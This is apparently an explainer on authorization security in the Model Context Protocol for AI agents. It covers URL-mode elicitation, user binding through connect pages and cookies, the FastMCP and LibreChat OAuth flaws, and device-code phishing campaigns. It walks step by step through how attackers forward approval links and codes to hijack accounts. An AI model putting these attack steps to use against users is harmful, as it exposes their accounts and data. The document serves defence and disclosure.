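The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An application such as Claude Desktop contains an MCP client, which calls tools such as file search on programs called MCP servers. Arcade, Composio and Scalekit each designed a user check for their own customers. Since November 2025, MCP's public specification has also included a user check, which applies to every server that sends users to a web page for approval.

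### Access to the server and access to the tool

Suppose Alice uses a desktop assistant with an MCP server that searches contracts. Her contracts are in Dropbox, so she has to give two approvals that are easy to confuse.

| | MCP authorization | External authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice allows | The assistant may call the MCP server | The MCP server may read her Dropbox |
| Where she logs in | At the MCP server's login service | At Dropbox |
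| Who keeps the token | The MCP client | The MCP server |

The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Elicitation* forbids the MCP client from ever receiving the Dropbox token and the MCP server from using the client's token at Dropbox. If the client got the Dropbox token itself, it would have to pass the token through the server, as Barbettini and Dawson (2025) point out in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*. The protocol's security guidance bans this, partly because the server's requests could then appear in Dropbox's logs under the wrong program's name.

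The MCP server therefore acts as a token vault. This arrangement is common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 of them (68%) connect to another service on the user's behalf.

Unlike the vaults described so far, an MCP server can identify Alice without relying on another company's application. Her access token from MCP authorization identifies her, usually in the `sub` (subject) field. But the assistant holds that token and the browser that opens Dropbox's page doesn't, so the server still has to verify who is using the browser.

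### What the server sends and what the client shows

Elicitation is MCP's term for when a server requests something from the user during a task. In form mode, the MCP client displays a form and sends the answers to the server, so servers must not use this mode to request passwords or keys. In URL mode, the server supplies the address of a web page, and the user responds on that page in a browser. Neither the client nor the language model receives what the user enters there.

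A URL-mode request contains the mode, the address and a message explaining why the server needs the user. The client must clearly show which server sent the request, display the full address, and get the user's consent before opening it. It must not fetch the page in advance, and it must open the page so that neither it nor the model can see the contents. The specification also recommends highlighting the domain and warning about suspicious addresses, such as those with lookalike characters from another alphabet.

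The client then replies to the server with "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. Alice may still close Dropbox's page, refuse the request or forget about it. Barbettini and Dawson note that such approvals can take minutes and that users abandon some of them. The server can be sure of an approval only when Dropbox sends the browser back with an authorization code and the server successfully exchanges that code for an access token.

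These client rules help Alice when a malicious server directs her to a deceptive page, but not when another user forwards her a link. Mallory's client shows her the full address, as the rules require, and she can copy it. If she then emails it to Alice, Alice has no MCP client in the process to display a warning.

### From Arcade's proposal to the November 2025 specification

Barbettini and Dawson, who both worked at Arcade, first proposed a separate MCP feature for sending users to a web page. When MCP gained form-mode elicitation in June 2025, they reworked their idea as a second elicitation mode. Barbettini posted the new proposal on GitHub on July 1 as nbarbettini (2025) and called the mode "oob", for out-of-band.

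Ten days later, *Building MCP Together* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) presented sample code for a GitHub tool. The code generates a state and a PKCE challenge, puts both into a link to GitHub's approval page, and sends the link to the user. It shows no check of who opens the link, so Mallory could forward it to someone else. Arcade had known of this attack since April and fixed the flaw in its own product that July.

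In their August 2025 talk, Luo and colleagues warned that MCP might have the same flaw. They also reported that Arcade had updated the proposal after their disclosure, and pointed to the proposal's section on phishing. The accepted proposal tells servers to verify the user's identity at both the beginning and the end of the flow. However, its OAuth example sends the user straight to GitHub, so a developer who copies it has no page on which to verify the user's identity at the beginning.

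The reviewers also had to consider whether the rules were enforceable. The draft banned web addresses from every other field of an elicitation request, so that clients could treat any links there as suspect. One reviewer, pcarleton, objected that a server for drafting emails might need to show the user a draft containing links, and a strict client would reject the request. The published rule is milder, saying that servers should not put links meant for clicking into forms and clients should not make such links clickable.

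The maintainers merged the proposal on November 13, and URL mode became part of the specification dated November 25. SiliconANGLE's *Arcade.dev and Anthropic advance MCP with new secure authorization flow* (2025) covered the launch the same day.

### The phishing scenario and the connect page

The November specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes the forwarded-link attack step by step, and the current version keeps the description almost unchanged. In this scenario, the attacker and the victim use the same honest MCP server, and the victim approves, believing that the link connects their own account.

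To prevent this, the server must ensure that the user who started the request is the user who completes the approval. The specification leaves the method to the developer but gives an example for servers that have a website. The server sends a link to its own "connect" page instead of Dropbox's page:

1. The MCP client calls a tool. The server reads the subject from the access token and records it with the new request.
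2. The server returns the address of its connect page, and the user opens it.
3. The connect page reads the login cookie in the browser and finds the subject of the person who is logged in.
4. If the two subjects match, the server sends the browser on to Dropbox. Otherwise it stops.
5. After the approval, Dropbox returns the browser to the server, which exchanges the code and stores the token under the recorded user.

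If Alice opens Mallory's link, the page stops before sending her to Dropbox because the access token identifies Mallory and the cookie identifies Alice. If Alice has no account at the server, the page also stops because she isn't logged in.

Amazon and the smaller vendors instead use a verification redirect, which checks the user after the approval. Even if the vault then rejects the token, Dropbox may save Alice's approval of the client and skip the consent page next time. A connect page stops the wrong user before the approval.

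The connect page also helps against interception, in which Mallory approves a request that Alice started. If Mallory copies Alice's link from a chat and opens it, the page detects that she isn't Alice and blocks her. If the server creates the Dropbox link only after this check, Mallory never sees the state she would need to attach her own Dropbox account to Alice's request.

### Where the comparison can fail

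**Mallory forwards the Dropbox address.** A check before the approval can't show who will approve. Mallory can open the connect page herself and pass the check because she made the request. The server then redirects her browser to Dropbox with a fresh state value. Instead of approving, she copies the Dropbox address and sends it to Alice. Alice approves, and her browser returns to the server with Mallory's state value.

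The server therefore needs a second check when the browser returns from Dropbox. The comparison of subjects establishes that the person who opened the connect page is the user who asked for the tool. To check that the returning browser belongs to that same person, the connect page can set a cookie tied to the state, and the server can require that cookie on return. Alice's browser doesn't have the cookie, so the server rejects the code before exchanging it. Together the two checks establish user binding, meaning that the user who asked for the tool is the person whose browser returns from Dropbox.

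A developer could easily miss the second check. The specification's diagram shows only one check at the return, which is that the redirect address belongs to the server. The text calls for "a normal OAuth flow" after the connect page, and a correct flow would include a state value tied to the browser. The accepted proposal is clearer because it calls for verification at both ends. The security guidance also spells out the cookie comparison, but for proxy servers, which have a separate consent problem.

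**Several people share a subject.** Suppose a company's staff share one agent, which has a single account at the MCP server. If they also use that account on the connect page, Mallory and Alice match, as they would under Composio's `default` user. If they log in with separate accounts, nobody matches the agent's account, and honest users can't connect their tools.

A subject is unique only within the login service that issued it. If the access token and the website's cookie come from different login services, the same person may have two different subjects, or two people may have the same one. The specification's example avoids this by taking the subject from the MCP server's own login service. A server that accepts several login services has to compare the issuer as well as the subject.

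**The server takes the expected user's name from the link.** Suppose the link contains a request number and the name of the expected user, and the connect page compares that name with the cookie. Mallory can replace her name with Alice's before forwarding the link. Alice's cookie then matches, but the request number still leads to Mallory's record. The specification requires the identity check to withstand changes to the link, so the expected user has to come from the server's record or from a value that the server has signed together with the request number.

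A server also must not send a link that already has access to a protected resource, because a malicious client could use the link to impersonate the user. This rules out a link that logs in whoever opens it as the person who asked. Such a link would also defeat the comparison, because Alice's browser would be logged in as Mallory.

**The server has no website.** Some MCP servers can't accept browser visits or read a login cookie. The specification still requires them to check the user by a different mechanism, but doesn't name one. A server that runs on Alice's own computer and serves only her has little risk of confusing her with another user. The risk is real for a server shared by many users without a web login, and its developer may have to add a login page or move the approval to a service that has one.

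### What changed in July 2026

The November 2025 specification let a server send requests to a client without waiting for a call from it. In April, the slides for Barbettini's *URL Elicitation deep dive* (2026) at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) still stated that a server may send a link at any time. Since the revision of July 28, 2026, a server can request something from the user only while it is processing a call from the client, and it puts the request in its reply.

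For Alice's contract search, the new flow works like this:

1. The MCP client calls the search tool, and the server finds no Dropbox token for Alice.
2. The server replies that it needs input. The reply contains the link to the connect page and can include `requestState`, a value in which the server records details of the pending request.
3. Alice agrees to open the link, and her browser goes through the connect page and Dropbox.
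4. The client repeats its call, with "accept" and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. If the approval is complete, the server returns the search results. If not, it can wait or ask again.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the features that this pattern replaced. The table shows the ones that affect approvals.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a server may send a link | At any time, or in response to a call | Only in response to a call |
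| How a request is identified | A required `elicitationId` | A value of the server's own choice |
| How the client learns the outcome | An optional notice from the server, or a retry | A retry |
| How a server links several calls | A protocol session or its own records | A handle that the server issues, or its own records |

The new pattern stops a server from interrupting a user with a link when no call is under way, but it doesn't stop Mallory, whose own client makes the call. Removing `elicitationId` doesn't remove the pending authorization identifier either. The server still needs a value in the link to match the browser to the request, and anyone who receives the link receives that value.

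The old completion notice went only to the client that had made the request. In a successful attack, that client was Mallory's, so she would have learned from the notice when Alice had approved. Under the new version, she can find out by repeating her call.

Developers need to handle the revision's new `requestState` value carefully because it passes through the MCP client, which the user controls. If it contains a user's name and the server trusts that name without verifying it, Mallory can change the name to Alice's. The specification already forbids servers to rely on an identity the client supplies without checking it, so when the client repeats its call, the server should use the access token to decide whose Dropbox token to fetch.

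A server no longer has to store anything just to ask a question, because `requestState` can carry the details. For external authorization, however, the server still has to store Alice's Dropbox token and link it to the right user.

### Guessed and stolen handles

Without protocol sessions, a server needs another way to link calls that belong to the same piece of work. It can issue a handle, such as a shopping cart or workflow number, and the client sends it back as an ordinary argument in later calls.

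The official guidance warns of state handle hijacking. Suppose the contract server saves Alice's search results under handle 7f3. Mallory guesses or finds the handle, then calls the same tool with 7f3 as the argument. If the server looks up the handle without checking whose it is, Mallory receives Alice's results. She can do this without sending Alice a link or accessing Alice's Dropbox account.

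Copying a handle may be the greater danger. A language model usually fills in a tool's arguments, so a handle can appear in the conversation and in any transcript that Alice shares. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends random handles and suggests that they expire. Neither measure stops someone who copies a handle while it is valid, so the guidance also forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity.

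Its remedy is to store the data under the user's identifier and the handle together, in the form `<user_id>:<handle>`. The user's identifier has to come from the verified access token. The lookups then go as follows:

| Caller | Handle sent | Key the server looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7f3 | alice:7f3 | Her search results |
| Mallory | 7f3 | mallory:7f3 | Nothing |

Mallory can't produce Alice's key, because she controls only the handle and not the subject in her token. But if user identifiers can contain a colon, a user called "al" who sends the handle "ice:7f3" would produce the same key as a user called "al:ice" who sends "7f3". Storing the user and the handle in separate database fields avoids this collision.

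The same method can protect the connect page if the user's identifier comes from the browser's login. When Mallory starts an approval, the server stores it under her name, such as mallory:9c2. If Alice opens the link, the page looks up alice:9c2 and finds nothing. Jinno's application at Amazon rejects forwarded links in much the same way.

### How far servers and clients comply

URL mode is spreading. On the day the maintainers merged the proposal for it, a developer linked the proposal to a change in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for agents and the programs that display them, has based its own elicitation feature on the July 2026 text and repeats the rules that clients must show the destination and obtain consent. However, a client can follow those rules while the server skips the identity check.

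The study by Zhou and colleagues gives a broader picture of servers. They searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones:

| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server in the first row has no subject to compare with a login cookie. Most of the ones the group sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records. A fixed key may be adequate for a server with one user, but if several people share the key, the server can't tell Mallory from Alice.

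The group then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 security flaws, with at least one in every server. These figures combine nine types of flaw, so they don't give a compliance rate for URL mode. The most widespread type affected 96.6% of the servers and concerned dynamic client registration, in which an MCP client registers itself with a server automatically. This method is part of MCP authorization rather than URL mode, and the July 2026 revision deprecates it.

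The 119 servers also make up only about 5% of the OAuth servers the researchers found. The researchers considered only servers that advertised automatic registration, and they had to exclude 316 of those because of strict company access controls, so the servers they could test may be weaker than average. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that a server checks its users just because the specification requires it. Many of the tested servers made mistakes in the initial approval that identifies the user, and the connect page depends on that identity being correct.

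## FastMCP: approval not tied to the browser that gave it

One such mistake affected FastMCP, an open-source Python library for building MCP servers. Before version 3.2.0, Mallory could send Alice a single GitHub link and then use an MCP server as Alice. The library asked users to approve each client, but it didn't check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one used to give that approval. The flaw, CVE-2026-27124, became public on March 31, 2026.

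### One GitHub registration for many clients

MCP clients are designed to register with a server automatically, but GitHub, Google and most company login systems require a developer to register each application by hand. FastMCP's *OAuth proxy* describes a proxy that lets MCP clients work with these login systems. The developer registers the MCP server with GitHub once and receives a client ID. Clients then register with the proxy, which sends all their users to GitHub under that ID.

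Suppose Alice connects a desktop assistant to an MCP server that searches code and logs its users in through GitHub.

1. **Registration.** The assistant gives the proxy a name and a redirect address.
2. **Consent.** The assistant opens the proxy's consent page in Alice's browser. The page shows the client's name, its redirect address and the permissions it wants.
3. **Login.** Alice approves, and the proxy sends her browser to GitHub with a state and a PKCE challenge of its own.
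4. **Callback.** GitHub returns her browser to the proxy with an authorization code. The proxy exchanges the code for a GitHub token and keeps that token.
5. **Second code.** The proxy creates its own authorization code and sends the browser to the assistant's redirect address with it.
6. **Access.** The assistant exchanges the second code for an access token to the MCP server, which treats whoever presents that token as Alice.

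Once Alice has approved one of the proxy's clients, GitHub may skip its consent page for all of them, as in the client ID confusion that the IETF draft addresses. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this danger the confused deputy problem. The proxy is the deputy, and an attacker tricks it into using its users' permissions for the attacker. The attack requires a shared client ID, automatic registration, a provider that remembers consent, and a proxy that doesn't request the user's consent for each client.

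FastMCP originally had no consent page. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) records the resulting flaw, which dates from October 2025 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Mallory could register a client with a redirect address on her own server and send Alice the proxy's authorization link. In the example that Miggo's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* reproduces, the victim had already approved access in Microsoft's Entra ID, which did not prompt for approval again, so the second code went straight to the attacker. Version 2.13.0 added the consent page to stop this.

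### How Mallory avoided showing Alice the consent page

The page protects Alice only if she has to pass through it. GCVE's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026) carries the advisory for the later flaw, in which Mallory answers the page herself:

1. Mallory connects her own client to the honest MCP server and approves it on the proxy's consent page.
2. The proxy redirects her browser to GitHub. She copies the GitHub address instead of continuing.
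3. She sends the address to Alice, who is logged in at GitHub and has connected a client to this server before.
4. GitHub skips its consent page and sends Alice's browser to the proxy, with a code for Alice's account and the state from Mallory's request.
5. The proxy accepts the state, exchanges the code, and sends Alice's browser to the redirect address of Mallory's client with a second code.
6. Mallory's client exchanges the second code for an access token and uses the server as Alice.

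Neither PKCE check stops Mallory, because the proxy made both the challenge and the verifier for the request to GitHub, and Mallory's client made both for the request to the proxy. She does need a redirect address she can read, such as a web server she runs. Many desktop clients receive the code at an address on the user's own computer, in which case the second code would go to Alice's machine.

The tester confirmed the attack only with GitHub, but the advisory concludes from the callback code that every provider that can skip its consent page is affected. It doesn't blame the providers, since many have good reason to skip the page. Even a visible GitHub page would be a weak defence, because it would name the honest server's registration rather than Mallory's client.

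### A missing browser check and a missing user check

As in cross-user session fixation, Mallory starts a request and Alice finishes it, but the outcome is different.

| | Cross-user session fixation | FastMCP before 3.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the pending request records | Mallory's user | Mallory's client |
| What Alice's login supplies | A token for her tool account | Her identity at the MCP server |
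| What Mallory ends up with | Her own user, connected to Alice's tool account | A client that is logged in as Alice |
| Missing comparison | The user who asked and the user at the browser on return | The browser that approved the client and the browser on return |

User binding can't fix the FastMCP flow because the proxy has no user identity when the request begins. The GitHub login establishes that identity, so there is no earlier one to compare it with. Vaultwarden's single sign-on had the same gap.

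The FastMCP flaw can expose more than one account. If the code-search server had stored a token for Alice's Dropbox, it would use that token for any client logged in as Alice, including Mallory's. A correct connect page wouldn't prevent this, because Alice had already connected her Dropbox properly and Mallory wouldn't need to connect it again.

### The cookie that ties consent to the callback

The repaired proxy sets a signed cookie when a user approves a client. When a browser returns from GitHub, the proxy checks that the cookie is present and belongs to the same request. If either check fails, it rejects the callback before exchanging the code. In the attack, the cookie is in Mallory's browser, so the proxy rejects the callback from Alice's.

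The consent form also needs protection. Otherwise, Mallory could use a web page to submit the form from Alice's browser, and her browser would then receive the cookie. FastMCP's *v3.2.0* lists a fix to the form's check against such forged submissions.

The advisory refers to the official MCP rules for proxies, most of which close a specific route around the consent page.

| Rule | What it prevents |
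|---|---|
| Record which clients each user has approved, and check the record before contacting the provider | Mallory's client using an approval that Alice gave to another client |
| Show the client's name, permissions and redirect address | Alice approving without seeing where her access will go |
| Block forged submissions, and stop other sites from embedding the page | Approval without a decision by Alice |
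| Store a random state in the browser's cookie or session only after approval, and compare it at the callback | A different browser finishing the request |
| Accept each state once, and only for a short time, such as ten minutes | Reuse of an old request |
| Require the redirect address to match the registered one exactly | Delivery of the code to another address |

If the proxy uses a cookie to remember consent, the cookie must identify the client. If it recorded only that Alice had consented, her consent would also apply to Mallory's client. The rules require a signature or a server-side session so that nobody can forge an approval in the cookie.

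They also prescribe settings for these cookies. The `__Host-` prefix prevents another site under the same parent domain from setting the cookie. `Secure` restricts it to encrypted connections, and `HttpOnly` hides it from scripts on the page. `SameSite=Lax` stops the browser from sending it with forms that other sites submit, but still allows it when the user follows an ordinary link or redirect. `SameSite=Strict` would break a callback check that relies on a cookie, because the browser wouldn't send the cookie when GitHub redirects the user back.

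### Why the cookie must come after approval

The MCP rules forbid the proxy from setting the state cookie as soon as the consent page loads, even though it already has the details of the request. A cookie set then would prove only that a browser had opened the page.

Suppose the proxy uses one state per request and allows the consent page to load more than once. Mallory approves her own client and copies the GitHub address, which contains the state. She then has Alice's browser open the consent page for the same request, and then the GitHub address. Alice can ignore or close the consent page.

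| Event | Cookie set when the page loads | Cookie set after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory approves in her browser | Her browser has the cookie | Her browser has the cookie |
| Alice's browser loads the consent page | Alice's browser has it too | Alice's browser has no cookie |
| Alice's browser returns from GitHub | The state matches | The proxy finds no matching cookie |
| Result | Mallory's client receives the code | The proxy rejects the callback |

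Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* describes a different library, which builds this order into its function calls. The developer calls `approveConsent` first and then `beginUpstream`, which creates the state and ties it to the browser with a cookie. At the callback, `finishUpstream` checks the state against the cookie and rejects a code that arrives in another browser. The consent form contains only a single-use handle, and the details of the request stay on the server, so a forged form can't substitute a different client.

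Mallory can still send Alice to the consent page and hope that she approves. A client that registers automatically can choose any name, including that of a well-known assistant, so the redirect address is better evidence of the client's identity. FastMCP also supports clients that identify themselves with a web address they control, and shows their verified domain on the page.

The rule on exact redirect addresses has proved harder to follow. FastMCP lets the port number vary for addresses on the user's own computer, because a desktop client often picks a free port when it starts. Developers can also allow addresses by pattern, which the MCP rules don't permit. A pattern that accepts everything under `/app/` could also accept `/app/../other`, which a browser resolves to `/other`. Version 3.3.0 rejects such paths, according to FastMCP's release notes. Version 3.4.3, from July 2026, added a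 check against redirect addresses that an automatically registered client hadn't registered, according to the changelog.

Developers can also switch the protection off by accident. In `external` mode, FastMCP skips both its consent page and the browser check, on the assumption that another system provides them. A developer who thinks GitHub's consent page is enough might choose this mode and bring back the flaw. FastMCP warns that ordinary consent at the provider generally isn't enough, but the mode suppresses the security warning in the server's log.

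The check can also reject honest users. If Alice approves two clients in separate tabs, the proxy has to keep a valid cookie entry for each. FastMCP v4.2.0 includes a fix that preserves these entries when approvals overlap.

### Remembered consent and the fix in version 3.3.0

Asking Alice every time is safe but tedious, so FastMCP has an optional mode that remembers her approval of a client and its redirect address. Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (2026) reports that versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could reuse a remembered approval without asking again when another site had sent the browser to the proxy.

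In this attack, Mallory runs a malicious MCP server, and Alice tries to connect her assistant to it. The server sends her browser to a login service that Mallory also controls. That service redirects the browser to the honest server's proxy, with a request in the name of a client that Alice has already approved. The proxy recognizes the approval and skips its page, and GitHub skips its page too. In the usual form of this attack, Alice's assistant then sends the resulting code to Mallory's service for exchange, because it began the login there.

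The new cookie check can't detect this because Alice's own browser goes through every step and has both the remembered approval and the fresh cookie for this request. The remaining defence is the consent page, which would show the honest server's name when Alice expected to connect to a different one.

Version 3.3.0, released on May 15, 2026, therefore checks `Sec-Fetch-Site`, a header in which the browser reports whether a request came from the same site. If the header is missing or indicates another site, the proxy shows the consent page even when it has a remembered approval. The proxy also no longer saves approvals for later visits unless the developer has turned on the remembering mode.

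The header is useful but doesn't prove that a request is legitimate. According to FastMCP, an attacker could get around the check with a malicious script on a related site or a chain of redirects within the same site. The check also makes remembered consent less convenient, because a legitimate web-based client that redirects Alice from its own site will trigger the page too. By default, FastMCP asks for consent every time, which doesn't depend on the header.

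### Four severity scores for one flaw

Security databases rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a set of questions about an attack into a score from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-27124 has received four scores. MITRE's *FastMCP* (2026), the official record, lists GitHub's score of 8.2, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) lists 7.5. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) shows a 6.5, added along with a "Moderate" rating, and the 6.1 that replaced it on April 22. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-27124 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) attributes the 6.1 to the US National Vulnerability Database.

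| Score | CVSS version | Does a user have to act? | Harm to confidentiality | Harm to integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 4.0 | No | None | High |
| 7.5 | 3.1 | No | None | High |
| 6.5 | 3.1 | Yes | None | High |
| 6.1 | 3.1 | Yes | Low | Low |

The 6.5 differs from the 7.5 only in requiring a user to act, which is more accurate because Alice has to open a link. The first three scores are also based on no harm to confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets Mallory use the server as Alice. If the 6.5 were recalculated with both kinds of harm rated high, version 3.1 would give 8.1. GitHub's 8.2 is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger on a server with private data, though the individual answers behind it are not.

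OpenCVE lists the estimated chance of exploitation as below 1%, and the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

### Similar flaws in LibreChat and n8n

LibreChat, an open-source chat application that can connect to MCP servers, had the user-binding flaw. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-31944* (2026), its callback stored tokens for the user who had started the flow without checking whether that user, or anyone, was logged in on the returning browser. A victim who opened an attacker's link could give the attacker access to services such as Outlook or Atlassian. LibreChat received the redirect itself, so it could have checked the login, unlike a vault on another site. The flaw has a score of 7.6, and version 0.8.3-rc1 fixes it.

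n8n, a platform for automated workflows, had the check, but an administrator could turn it off. OSV's *GHSA-vpgc-2f6g-7w7x* (2026) describes a setting, `N8N_SKIP_AUTH_ON_OAUTH_CALLBACK`, that made the callback skip checking who owned the state. An attacker could then get a victim's tokens stored in the attacker's own credential, which is n8n's name for a saved connection. The setting is off by default, and version 2.8.0 fixes the flaw. The advisory has two severity scores, 4.7 and 6.3, and only the lower one includes action by the victim as a requirement.

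A user-binding check would not stop attacks that exploit two later n8n flaws, because the attacker both starts and finishes the approval. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-45732* (2026), a user with permission only to read a shared credential could reconnect it to their own outside account. Other people's workflows would then send their data to that account. The endpoint checked for permission to read the credential when it should have required permission to change it.

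The other flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-65594* (2026), let an ordinary n8n member approve access to another user's MCP workflow. The workflow then ran with its owner's stored credentials, while the attacker chose the inputs and read the results. n8n identified the user who gave the approval but didn't check whether that user had the right to give it.

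## Approval by typed code: chat-app agents and device logins

Checking user binding is easiest when the browser that returns from the provider also has the application's login cookie. Some agents can't rely on that cookie. An agent in Slack or Telegram identifies its users by their chat accounts, and an agent on a remote server may have only a command line. In both cases, the user may have to type a short code from one screen into another.

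### Why a redirect can't reach a conversation

Suppose Alice asks an agent in Slack to summarize a contract in her Dropbox. Slack reports which account sent the message, so the application can identify Alice when it requests an authorization link from its token vault. The agent posts the link, and Alice opens it in her browser. After she approves, Dropbox returns the browser to the vault. A verification redirect could then send the browser to the application's website, but Alice's session is in Slack and she has never logged in to that website.

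Luo and colleagues explained in their 2025 talk that a redirect can easily open a chat app, because phones and computers can pass certain web addresses to an installed app. Reaching the agent inside that app is much harder. The app opens, but the agent gets no confirmation of which chat account belongs to the user who just returned from Dropbox.

Microsoft's solution is to add a typed code, or PIN, to the ordinary OAuth flow. Copilot Studio and Azure AI Bot Service use a token vault called the Bot Framework Token Service. On a website, the vault can check the user with a verification redirect. In a chat app, the approval ends like this:

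1. Dropbox returns Alice's browser to the vault.
2. The browser shows Alice a PIN.
3. Alice copies the PIN into her conversation with the agent.
4. The agent sends the PIN to the vault, which verifies it before the agent can use her Dropbox.

The application's developer doesn't need a website with a login, but the agent has to accept the PIN and pass it on. Alice has to take one more step than she would with an automatic redirect.

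### What the PIN proves

A correct PIN shows that the person typing in the chat has seen the browser that finished the approval, or got the PIN from someone who has. If Mallory forwards her link to Alice, Alice's browser shows the PIN, but it has to be entered from Mallory's chat account. Mallory can't finish the connection without the PIN, so a single click from Alice is no longer enough.

Mallory can still ask Alice for the code. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026), the IETF's guidance on approvals that involve two devices, describes a caller who claims to work for a support desk and asks the user to read back a code. Mallory could tell Alice that a document needs verification and that a code will appear after Alice approves. When the code appears, Mallory's story becomes more believable. Mallory doesn't need to call, because a fake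 web page could ask Alice to enter the code.

The vault also has to tie each PIN to the chat account that made the request. Kasselman and colleagues warn of a variant in which a service accepts a valid code from anyone, so Alice can start a request and read the code to Mallory, who enters it in a different request. If the vault accepts the PIN only from Alice's account, Mallory can't use it, and other members of a shared channel can't use it to access Alice's files even if she pastes it there by mistake.

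This doesn't prevent interception. Mallory can open Alice's link, approve access to Mallory's own Dropbox and persuade Alice to type the resulting PIN into the chat. Asking Alice to confirm the connected account would reduce the risk, as it does on a web application's return page.

### How a device login works

Command-line agents often use the device authorization grant, defined in the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant* (RFC 8628, 2019). It was made for devices on which logging in is awkward, such as smart TVs and printers. According to the security company Push Security, people now use it mainly for command-line tools, and many encounter it every day.

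The code travels in the opposite direction from the PIN. The user reads it on the device that wants access and types it into a browser:

1. The agent's program contacts the provider, which returns a device code, a user code and the address of an approval page. The device code is long, and the program keeps it secret. The user code is short enough to type.
2. The program displays the address and the user code.
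3. Alice opens the page in any browser, types the user code, logs in and approves.
4. The program has meanwhile been polling, which means sending the device code every few seconds to ask whether the approval is complete. After Alice approves, the provider replies with an access token and often a refresh token.

The provider never has to redirect a browser back to the program, so the program can run on a machine without a browser. Security companies usually call the typed value a "device code" too, and they call tricking someone into typing it "device code phishing".

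In this grant, the provider can't identify the user who opened the request, because nobody has logged in at step 1. The provider receives a network address and the client's ID, which is usually public for a command-line tool. It can't set a cookie to check later, because Alice's browser isn't involved yet. Her login in step 3 is the first time the provider identifies any user, so it has no earlier user to compare her with.

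A token vault may have a user's name on record, but that doesn't establish that the same user approved the access. In an example from Arcade's *User Authentication Patterns*, a command-line tool that posts to Twitter starts the device flow with a user identifier, prints the address and code, and polls for the result. The developer's program supplies the identifier, so the identifier doesn't show who later types the code.

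Mallory can therefore run step 1 herself and send the user code to Alice. Alice types it on the provider's real page and approves, and Mallory's program collects the token at its next poll. Mallory has the code from the start, so she needs nothing back from Alice, whereas with the PIN Alice would have to approve and then also give Mallory the number.

A stronger login doesn't help much, because Alice herself logs in on the provider's own site and completes any multi-factor authentication, such as a prompt on her phone after the password. Push Security notes that the attack even gets past passkeys. They stop ordinary phishing because they work only on the genuine site, but Alice is on the genuine site when she approves Mallory's request. Microsoft still recommends such logins in its April 2026 advice on device codes, and they do protect against stolen passwords.

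### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues didn't look for victims of forwarded links to token vaults, but there is extensive evidence of real attacks using device codes, mostly on Microsoft work accounts. The victims typed a code and approved the request, as users of a command-line agent do, although they weren't approving AI agents.

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (February 13, 2025) describes a group that had used the method since August 2024 against targets including governments, defence companies, universities and energy companies on several continents. The attackers posed as a prominent person on WhatsApp, Signal or Teams, then emailed an invitation to an online meeting, in which the "meeting ID" was a user code. Once inside an account, they searched its email for words such as "password" and "ministry" and sent similar invitations to the victim's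 colleagues.

Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group served Russian interests, and in July 2026 identified it as part of a larger group, Midnight Blizzard. CyberScoop's *Threat researchers spot ‘device code’ phishing attacks targeting Microsoft accounts* reported that Microsoft didn't say how many accounts the attackers had reached.

In 2026, criminals automated the method. Microsoft's user codes last 15 minutes, so a code sent by email had often expired before the victim read it. In a campaign Microsoft described in April 2026, the attackers' web page requested a new code only when the victim clicked the link. The page often copied the code to the victim's clipboard, opened Microsoft's real login page and checked every three to five seconds whether the victim had finished. The attackers also used generative AI to tailor emails to each victim's job.

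Microsoft linked this activity to EvilTokens, a phishing service for hire. A consultancy's summary, *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (Heaton, 2026), gives the price as $1,500 plus $500 a month. On September 22, Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted the service.

Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026) covers another kit, which the security company Group-IB found in at least nine languages and traced to 155 web domains, 97 of which showed signs of use. Help Net Security's *How attackers turned a Teams meeting booking into a device code phishing* (2026) describes a separate case from November, in which a fake Teams scheduling page offered an employee of a construction company a call with an executive from another firm. The page displayed the user code as a "Booking Reference", with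 a countdown to hurry the victim. After the approval, it sent the victim to a real booking site.

The available counts measure different things:

| Period | Source of the count | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| March to early May 2026 | Mimecast, an email security company | Over 50,000 phishing campaigns |
| February to September 2026 | Heaton, on EvilTokens | Over 12,000 inboxes at more than 10,000 organizations |
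| November 2026 | Huntress, a security company | 468 rogue devices, tied to 326 user identities at 305 organizations |

The Mimecast figure, from *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit* (Vekaria, Archa and colleagues, 2026), counts attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded. The EvilTokens figure comes from a small consultancy rather than the investigators, so it is weaker evidence than the Huntress count. Device codes were also a small part of the phishing problem in early 2026. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million fraudulent business emails in the first quarter and wrote that device code phishing had not yet reached the scale of the main trends.

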